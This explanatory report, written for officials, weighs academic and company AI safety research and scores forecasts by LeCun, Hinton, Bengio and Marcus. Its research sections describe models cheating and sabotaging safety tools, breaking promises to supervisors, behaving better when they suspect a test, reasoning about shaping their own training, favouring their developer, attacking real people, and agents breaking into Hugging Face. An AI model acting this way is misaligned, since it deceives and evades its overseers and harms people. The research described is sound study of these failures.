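Nobody has yet tested how well this proposal predicts which claims will last, but it explains why an academic can be out of date on one question and reliable on another. A psychologist who studied how people respond to GPT-4's confident mistakes may still have a lot to teach a legislator, even though newer models make fewer such mistakes.

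Patterns of error are the hardest findings to judge, and they include many safety findings. They are easier to judge if the researchers tested several generations of models. Suppose three successive models make a certain mistake in 30%, 18% and 9% of cases. The problem is shrinking as models improve, so a paper about the first model is a poor guide to later ones. If the rates are instead 30%, 29% and 31%, greater capability has not helped so far, and the next model will probably have the problem too. Some safety findings have carried over to newer models in this way, though a change in how companies train their models could still break the pattern.

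The surest check is to run part of the experiment again. Iacono recommends choosing a small set of cases in advance, including the hardest ones and the most important failures, and trying them on a newer model before publication. This takes far less work than repeating the whole study, but the researchers had clearly done something like it in only 3 of the 40 papers. The check also requires a record of exactly which model they first tested, which only 7 of the 40 papers included.

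When a professor cites a study of what AI cannot do, an official should therefore ask which model the researchers tested, when and with what settings, and whether anyone has repeated the test on a current model. A professor can answer these questions without special access, and doing so deals with most of the problems these audits found. If the professor can't answer, the claim may still be right, but the official should treat it as a description of an older model.

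## Safety experiments done from outside the companies

Most academic papers test models about a year behind the frontier, but researchers without privileged access have still made important discoveries in AI safety. In early 2025, one such group found that training a model to write bad code could make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. OpenAI and Anthropic followed up, partly with experiments that no outsider could have run. Outsiders' access limits what they can discover, and the value of their findings to a legislator depends on whether the same thing happens in stronger models.

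### Faults that any customer can find

Owain Evans, who directs the non-profit Truthful AI, described one such fault in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. When users asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Anthropic's Claude gave lower odds if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI instead. Anybody can run this test, because the questions differ only in the name of the company. But only Anthropic could find out whether something in Claude's training caused the bias.

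Outsiders can also learn from the reasoning that some models write out. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that a Chinese model sometimes considered how its actions would affect future training. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts of routine tests and had not tried to provoke it. They worry because a model with bad goals could behave well during training to stop its developer from changing those goals, though in their examples the model seemed to be protecting goals its developer intended. They want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, but outsiders usually see only the finished model.

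### Emergent misalignment

Evans also worked on the best-known outside experiment, led by Jan Betley and published in *Nature* in January 2026. It depended on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, in which OpenAI trains a private copy of a model on examples a customer uploads. Betley and colleagues never saw GPT-4o's internal workings.

"Emergent Misalignment" fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When the model was then asked about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although nothing in the training examples had expressed such views. The title refers to the finding that training on a narrow task can make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects.

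The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance. The lower figure is fairer, though it would still be alarming in a product that millions of people use.

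Two control conditions narrowed down the cause. A copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning alone was not enough to cause it. A copy fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer-security class did not become broadly misaligned either, which rules out the flaws alone. The cause seems to have been training on examples that gave people flawed code without telling them.

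### What OpenAI found inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and got the same effect from bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it misaligned, but training it on the correct answers did not. One copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

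A university with enough money for fine-tuning could have done all of this, but the rest of the study needed OpenAI's own models. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, so safety training had neither caused the misalignment nor protected against it.

They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each attempt. When they rewarded wrong answers, the reasoning model o3-mini became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". A score carries much less information than 6,000 written answers, so the model had probably learned something about malicious characters before this training.

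To look for those characters, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often match to concepts. From the 2.1 million features it produced, they took 1,000 whose activity had risen after fine-tuning, and strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's answers changed. Ten strongly affected misalignment, and a "toxic persona" feature had the largest effect. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in copies that already had it. Further training on only 200 harmless examples also fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

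Fourteen months after OpenAI explained the effect, academics were able to use a similar analysis to check the explanation on other models and extend it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Bonn, examined four open-weight models and also found features for deceptive and manipulative characters. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a public training dataset for the likely origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

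### Does it happen in every model?

Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained some copies of each open-weight model on insecure code and others on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two groups, because any fine-tuning can make a model slightly worse behaved. One of their prompts was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code.

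The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. But of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed it in both training runs, which used different random settings. Three others showed it in one run. A university that tested only models of up to 120 billion parameters would have found no consistent effect and might have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o was safe to train on bad code.

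Larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect strength. This correlation is based on few large models, and Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published its size.

The training examples matter as well as the model's size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B, but bad medical examples made about 42% of its answers misaligned. The rate for a model a quarter of that size was 0–9%. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports examples produced misalignment rates of 27% to 35%. A small model that resists one kind of bad example may therefore be vulnerable to another.

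Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect an avoidable result of training for too long. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before it became measurably misaligned. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early would have prevented it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. But in further tests with hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, so stopping early may sometimes only hide the problem.

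*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a similar result for three fixes of the kind companies use. The fixes reduced the bad behaviour, but what remained appeared only in particular contexts. This somewhat supports Bengio's suspicion that companies' fixes can hide misalignment, although the result concerns models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

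Even careful outside studies tend to leave out the largest models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, including one released in August 2026. It excludes "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their network for each word, because the usual fine-tuning method affects them differently. It also turns reasoning off. These choices make the comparison between the eight fair, but both open models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect were mixture-of-experts models with more than 200 billion parameters. The study avoids the old models that Gringras and Salahshoor complained about, but it provides little evidence about frontier models.

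### Training that companies really use

Betley and colleagues deliberately made GPT-4o misaligned. A company can also test whether its ordinary training causes misalignment unintentionally. Anthropic, for example, trained a model in real coding environments from Claude's development, and the model learned to cheat. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

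OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues studied cheating on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Outsiders cannot easily work out why the two companies' results differ, because the cause may lie in the companies' private training environments.

Researchers with inside access do not always use the largest model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, found that training data could pass safety screening and still make a small research model misaligned. An outsider would have struggled to obtain a realistic copy of the company's screening system. But Anthropic's researchers still have to ask, as university researchers would, whether a result from a small model applies to Claude.

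### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass a preference to another through data that seemed unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They ask it for unrelated material, such as continuations of number sequences, and fine-tune a "student" model on the results. When they then ask the student about animals, it may prefer cats too.

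The effect can also transmit misalignment. This matters because companies often train models on text that other models wrote, and a person checking a list of numbers would see nothing wrong.

The study was partly company work. The lead authors, Cloud and Minh Le, were in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Samuel Marks worked at Anthropic. The other authors, including Evans and Betley, came from outside the frontier companies. But the basic experiment can be done without a company's help. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats it on open-weight models with about 4 and 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 training examples and 50 questions to measure the student model's preference.

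Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same model. In a simplified case, suppose a model has only two weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and that learning to love cats changed the teacher's weights by +0.3 and −0.1. The student still has the original weights. For an unrelated input of (1, 2), each model multiplies its first weight by 1 and its second by 2, then adds the results. The teacher's output is therefore 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 higher than the student's.

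Training corrects the student in proportion to this difference and to the input. With a step size of 1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the matching changes and add them:

(0.3 × 0.1) + (−0.1 × 0.2) = 0.01

A positive result means the two models have moved in broadly the same direction. In this example the result always equals the square of the difference in outputs, here 0.1². A square can't be negative, so no input can push the student away from the change that made the teacher's outputs favor cats. The theorem extends this to large networks if the training steps are small enough. If the student had started with different weights from the teacher, the difference in outputs would partly reflect their starting points, and the result could be negative.

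The theorem shows that a shared starting point helps, but not that it is necessary. It had looked necessary because Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started separately. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) has since found transfer between models that did not share their initial weights, training text, size or architecture. It used base models, which have not been further trained as chatbots, so the result may not apply to commercial products. But it means a company can't assume that training on another developer's output is safe just because the two models are unrelated.

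Other researchers dispute what causes the effect. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an argument that it is a by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also found the effect without LoRA, which counts against that explanation. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Blank and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that instructing a teacher model to love cats works much like adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, and that the student model learns a similar pattern.

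Outsiders with open-weight models have also learned more about what to check for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's own trait may miss some of the effect. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports that in chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly. None of this shows how often subliminal learning affects a frontier model. Finding out would require knowing which models produced its training data, which companies rarely publish.

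### An experiment that needed OpenAI

A model trained with reinforcement learning may do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts will be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its attempts. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell which from the model's behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study Apollo Research did with OpenAI, presents a way to tell the two apart.

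An outsider with API access could tell a model that the grader and the user have different preferences, but strong models may recognize such a conflict as a test, as GPT-5.5 did. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set might describe a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI leaders who want double ones. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy then used more single quotation marks than the second, the model was following the grader.

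The documents had to include both parties' preferences because, in early trials, the researchers described only one party's wishes and models inferred that the other party would want the same.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They tested three choices of coding style and all six pairings of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, European Union law. Each comparison needed two copies, so there were 36 copies of each version and 144 in all. Later versions of o3 followed the grader more, while results for the pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. If the later versions had just been better at absorbing documents in general, results for all the pairings would probably have changed.

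A further test involved honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues measured how often an early and a late version did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
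| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's by about 68. The late version had broken its promise almost as often before it saw any of the documents, and it became mostly honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A good score on an honesty test might therefore show only that the model expected honesty to be rewarded.

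No outsider could have done this alone, because OpenAI does not release versions of o3 saved during training, let alone ones without safety training. Apollo's staff conceived the research, but OpenAI's Jenny Nitishinskaya did most of the training. Outsiders could repeat other parts of the study. Redwood Research had separately trained two open-weight models on coding tasks where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one measure, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

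The open-weight experiments show that rewarding cheating during training can make a model follow its grader more. The o3 experiment shows that this tendency grew in a company's real training run. Both mostly used short coding tasks, and the o3 experiment covers only one run, in which the tendency grew less on some tests than on others. o3 had been on sale for 15 months when the paper came out, so even a partnership with OpenAI did not produce published evidence about its newest model.

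### Behaviour that appears first in the strongest models

Some behaviour is rare or absent in small models and common in the most capable ones. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, notes that frontier models have become better at recognising tests as their general abilities have grown. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Monitoring models in use is also getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release tests that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

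Anthropic can look inside its models for signs that they suspect a test. According to company figures that cheema discusses, internal activity in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic did not say whether this influence made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema, an outsider, noticed this gap by reading a public document, but only Anthropic or its testers could use the same internal evidence to fill it.

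Once a model is on sale, outsiders can sometimes measure whether it behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts without that sentence and 53% with it.

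The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result tentative. Four days earlier, peralice had written that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are being tested. That was a fair description of the models then on sale, but a new release overturned it.

Other unusual behaviour differs between models only in degree. During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in replications of the incident, the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies had it too. An outsider who could test only those models would have found the problem but underestimated how serious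 it could get.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need white-box access, because a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Apollo evaluates models, so it would benefit from such access, but Anthropic's use of internal evidence supports the argument.

### What small and public models can establish

Results do sometimes carry over to larger models. Anthropic had AI agents search for training methods that reduce faults such as deception, and the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. That is encouraging, but going from 7 billion parameters to the 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3.1 means a model about 96 times as large. How well a result carries over also depends on what the researchers want to claim:

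| Claim | What small or public models can show | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| This kind of training can cause this fault | Enough to establish it, given good controls | Whether it happens in the frontier model in question |
| This is how the fault works | A tested explanation, if the weights are open | Evidence that the frontier model works in the same way |
| The fault gets worse as models grow | A trend, if researchers test many sizes | Models at the frontier, where the trend may change |
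| A frontier model does not have the fault | Very little | Thorough tests of that model, including its internal activity |
| The fault is common in a company's training or products | Almost nothing | The company's training records and logs of real use |

Safety researchers often need to show only that a problem can occur. Betley and colleagues found one clear case in which training a model on insecure code had broad effects, and this was enough to refute the assumption that narrow training has only narrow effects. They did not have to show that any company was training its models this way. OpenAI could then investigate the cause. Even without having seen an unreleased model, Bengio can use such evidence to argue that current training methods are unreliable.

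Experts who want to reassure the public need evidence of the fourth kind, which small models can't supply. Evidence from small models can't establish the fifth kind of claim either, so a scientist who cites emergent misalignment as proof that today's commercial models are secretly malicious goes well beyond the evidence.

Outsiders can partly make up for their lack of access to frontier models by studying the largest open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3.1 was big enough to show an effect that most smaller models did not, and anyone with enough computing power can inspect its internal activity. But few universities can afford to work with models of that size.

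## How eminent scientists' predictions about language models turned out

Officials who cannot tell which expert is right today can look at what the experts said a few years ago. Goldman thought a track record might be a non-specialist's best evidence, and both sides of the AI dispute use this kind of evidence. LeCun's critics quote his claim that not even "GPT-5000" would know what happens to an object on a moving table, while Hinton's critics quote his advice to stop training radiologists. Both men were wrong about something, but we can't judge from these quotations how wrong they were, or whether people inside the companies did any better.

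### Scoring a forecast

Anyone can score a forecast like "There is a 70% chance that an AI system will pass this exam by the end of 2027", because it includes a date, a probability and a test that will settle it. "AI will transform medicine" includes none of these.

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 95% chance scores 0.95², or about 0.90, while one who gave it a 60% chance scores 0.36.

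The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, penalises overconfidence heavily, but a single failure is weak evidence about a whole record. Suppose an expert makes ten forecasts at 95% and nine come true. The average score is (9 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) ÷ 10, or about 0.09. A cautious colleague who gave each of the ten events 60% scores (9 × 0.16 + 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.18, which is about twice as bad. If journalists quote only the failed forecast, the expert will look worse than the colleague despite having the better overall score.

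Experts' failed predictions tend to get more attention than their successful ones. In the mid-2000s, LeCun backed convolutional networks, a kind of neural network for recognising images, when hand-designed methods still beat them. He was proved right once researchers had larger datasets and faster chips, but that success now gets little press coverage.

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio have mostly made their predictions in interviews and lectures, without probabilities, so we can't calculate real Brier scores for them. Treating "never" as near-certainty would give one failed prediction nearly the worst possible score, even though people say "never" loosely. The best we can do is find the original wording of each prediction and judge whether it has failed, is still open or was never testable.

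### LeCun's table

LeCun gave his best-known example in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, published in January 2022 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*, transcript). He described putting an object on a table and pushing the table, which obviously moves the object too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so a model trained on text, however powerful, was "never going to learn about this".

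The claim failed quickly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer such questions easily. Open-weight models trained only on text, such as DeepSeek-V3, can answer them too, so a model doesn't need to be trained on images, as GPT-4 was. LeCun seems to have assumed that a model can learn only the facts that somebody has written down. But a model trained on millions of stories about trays, carts and spilled drinks can work out what happens to a phone on a table, even if no sentence in its training data describes it.

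His exact example is no longer a good test, because the transcript is online and newer models may have been trained on it. A better test would change the details, for instance by putting a shoebox on a sledge and asking what happens to the keys inside.

### Errors that compound

LeCun's most technical argument concerns the way language models write. They are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and use everything written so far to choose the next. In slides for a lecture at the University of Washington, LeCun (2024) wrote that such models "are doomed" and cannot be made factual. He let e stand for the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Demin, in *Objective-Driven AI*, gives the resulting formula in notes on a lecture that LeCun delivered at MIT in July 2023. The probability that an answer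 of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01 and the answer is 1,000 tokens long, this is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so fewer than one answer in 20,000 would be correct.

Now suppose the model corrects 95% of its mistakes before it finishes. The rate of uncorrected mistakes then falls from 0.01 to 0.0005 per token, and the probability of a correct answer rises to about 0.61. The table gives the results for other lengths, all assuming one mistake per 100 tokens before correction.

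| Mistakes the model corrects | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 95% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

LeCun was right that a model is more likely to fail on longer tasks. A model that corrects 95% of its mistakes does well on a short answer but almost always fails on a very long one. But the table also shows that success depends heavily on the share of mistakes the model corrects, and his formula leaves out correction.

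According to *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), the algebra is correct, but it describes real systems only if errors are independent and the model can never recover from them. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption when he spoke to Fridman again in 2024, and that Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself. Critics in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an online discussion of the argument, similarly suggested that a model could learn to recover from errors by training on examples of corrected mistakes.

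Another problem is that LeCun defines e to count only fatal mistakes, the ones that take an answer outside the set of correct answers. If a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112, checks, and changes it to 102, the final answer is correct, so the slip doesn't count. Fatal mistakes can be much rarer than the slips a reader notices, so someone who sees a chatbot get one word in a hundred wrong would be mistaken to use 0.01 for e.

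LeCun was inconsistent about how to fix compounding errors. The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces posts from 2023 in which he wrote that training could reduce e, the chance of error at each token, but that a real solution would require models that are not autoregressive. *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (bitdribble, 2023) reports him conceding in May of that year that adding a planner or a chain of thought on top of the model could solve the problem. These are a listener's notes, so the wording may not be his. If he did say it, he was nearly right, because companies later trained models that write out long working, check it and revise it, while still producing one token at a time.

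He nevertheless repeated that autoregressive models were doomed in a seminar at New York University in September 2025, PPC Land reported. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an operation with more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents did not need to get every step right, because when one attempt failed they could try another. The argument has failed for systems that can check their work and retry, but it is still a fair warning about long tasks in which neither people nor the model can detect errors.

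### LeCun's case in late 2026

In May 2024, LeCun told the *Financial Times* that large language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", according to Slashdot. Mathematics is one of the clearest examples of reasoning, and by September 2026 even the Fields medallists who objected to AI companies' methods conceded that language models could solve major open problems.

LeCun has since changed his emphasis. In a speech in Seoul in October 2026, he said that the models did very well in programming and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, and that most of the physical world is far less predictable. As evidence, he said that there were still no robots that could do a task without any training, and no cars that could drive themselves anywhere in any conditions, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*,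 2026, a Chinese report of the speech). He may be right, but he did not make an exception for mathematics when he said in 2024 that the models could not reason.

He thinks machines need world models to act sensibly in the physical world. His example in 2022 was a driver beside a cliff, who doesn't turn the wheel to the right because he knows the car would go over the edge. A system that learns only by trial and error would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times before it learned this. With a good world model, a machine could simulate many sequences of actions and choose the one with the best result, much as engineers have planned rocket trajectories since the 1960s.

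A month after the Seoul speech, LeCun supported this view with a calculation, which IT之家 also reported. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, which is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in at least as much raw data through sight alone as the model has from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

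LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. Most of what reaches the eye is the same as it was a second earlier, so a terabyte of vision may teach a child much less than a terabyte of books teaches a model. People born blind get none of this visual data and become just as intelligent as anyone else. They do have touch, hearing and bodies, so LeCun could still be right that some contact with the physical world is necessary. But companies already train their main models on images and sound as well as text, so his claim about text alone may never be properly tested.

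| LeCun's claim | When he made it | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table under it | 2022 | Failed |
| The best AI systems have less common sense than a house cat | 2022 | Never testable without an agreed measure of common sense |
| ChatGPT will fade away | 2023 | Failed so far |
| Compounding errors doom autoregressive models | 2023–2025 | Failed where models can check their work |
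| Language models cannot reason | 2024 | Failed in mathematics and programming |
| Simply scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI | 2025 | Open, but hard to test because companies now do much more than scale them up |
| Machines need world models to understand the physical world | 2022–2026 | Open |

LeCun's claim about reasoning would have held up better if he had limited it to robots and cars. He made the claim about scaling on Big Technology Podcast, where he said there was "absolutely no way" it would work. The last claim matters most to him, since he left Meta to build world models (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), but it needs a clearer test. If a language model learned to run a household robot well, LeCun could say that it must have acquired a world model during training, and his critics could say that it had managed without one. He would have to state in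 advance which kind of system he expects to fail, at what task and by when.

His "zero concerns" about extinction, which Forlini reported, can't be scored. The phrase describes his state of mind, and every year humanity survives is compatible with both his view and Hinton's.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. This is a better forecast than most because it gives a date and is close to testable. It also combines a prediction about what software could do with advice about a profession.

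The advice was bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 and that demand for them was growing fast. Siddiqui (2026) describes a continuing shortage of radiologists as the number of scans rises, in *Addressing Radiology’s Workforce Crisis*. Gonzalez reports in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* that the Neiman Institute, which studies radiology policy, also finds that workloads are rising. *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026) puts the growth in demand over the decade at 26%, though this is an opinion piece.

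*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging technologists than a labour market of its size should have. People also use this figure against Hinton, but technologists operate the scanners, and he was talking about the doctors who read the images.

Radiologists can become busier even as software takes over part of their work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radiologists spend half their time reading images and that AI cuts reading time by 30%. Each scan then takes 15% less of a radiologist's time. If the number of scans rises by 40%, hospitals need 19% more radiologists (0.85 × 1.4 = 1.19). Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was also risky because training is slow. American doctors train for about five years after medical school to become radiologists, so if hospitals had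 stopped taking trainees in 2017, they would have had no new radiologists from about 2022.

Hinton's technical prediction was more accurate, although he expected it to come true too soon. Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that AI systems can now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and put urgent scans first, and that some can draft a preliminary interpretation. Wu still wants trainees to learn these tasks, because doctors can't safely delegate work unless they can recognise when the machine is wrong. So ten years on, software does much of what Hinton had in mind, but usually alongside a radiologist.

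Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This reasonably defends his prediction but not his advice, which was about the whole job.

In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, written for a conservative news site, Bolt (2026) cites Hinton's mistake as a reason to doubt his present warnings. The mistake is relevant because Hinton was very confident about how an institution outside his field would respond to a new technology, and his estimate of the risk of extinction also depends on how institutions respond. But the fact that hospitals adopted AI more slowly than he expected in 2016 would be an odd reason to conclude that AI systems cannot become dangerous.

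### Bengio before ChatGPT

Bengio, by contrast, underestimated how advanced the field was. In his October 2026 letter to company researchers, he writes that when ChatGPT came out he realised the field was "much more advanced than I and many others in the field had assumed". Until then he had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a fix in time.

He is recalling a general expectation, so there is no dated forecast to score. People who change their minds also sometimes exaggerate how wrong they used to be, because it makes a better story. Still, the admission counts against him as a forecaster, since he did not foresee what neural networks were about to do despite being one of the world's leading experts on them.

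Bengio underestimated AI before 2022, which weakens the common criticism that he is a habitual alarmist. We would expect an alarmist to have overestimated it. But a scientist who has missed one surprise may overcorrect and expect the next one too soon. We can check whether Bengio has done this only if he gives dates and probabilities for what he now fears.

### Marcus and Kambhampati

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is a longtime critic of language models. He listed simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong and argued that a system needs more than large amounts of text to understand the world. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried the same questions on a newer version of GPT-3 and bet that larger models would stop making such mistakes. In *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that OpenAI had given him access to its tools,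 while Marcus said the company had refused him access and he had to go through friends.

Researchers at New York University replied in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). They objected that Alexander had tested only examples that GPT-3 got wrong in 2020, a method that can find improvements but not new mistakes. In their own tests, GPT-3 succeeded on 71 of 157 examples in 2020 (45%) and 40 of 80 in 2022 (50%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. When asked how many frogs were on a log if there were six, two left and three joined, it correctly answered seven in 2020 but wrongly answered five in 2022.

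They were right about the method and that GPT-3 had improved little. But Alexander was right on the larger question, because later models answer such questions easily. Marcus correctly described the models of the time but expected their faults to last much longer than they did.

He deserves credit for also making claims that people can check. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on what AI would still be unable to do in 2029. It would not be able to:

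- watch a film and say accurately what was going on
- do the same for a novel
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Marcus would win the bet unless AI passed at least three of the five tests. Musk did not accept it, and three years remain. The cooking test looks safest for Marcus because it needs a robot. The proof test looks much less safe for him than it did in 2022, now that models do research-level mathematics.

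Marcus still holds his main position. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he calls himself "at least modestly bullish" on human-level AI but does not expect it to come from large language models. In *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a conversation at the World Science Festival, he argued that the industry was quietly abandoning the idea that scale alone would be enough. He has a point, because companies have added reinforcement learning, web search and the ability to run code. But the resulting systems are still built around large language models, and few readers in 2022 would have taken the title of his best-known essay that year, "deep learning is hitting a wall", to mean that deep learning would succeed with some additions.

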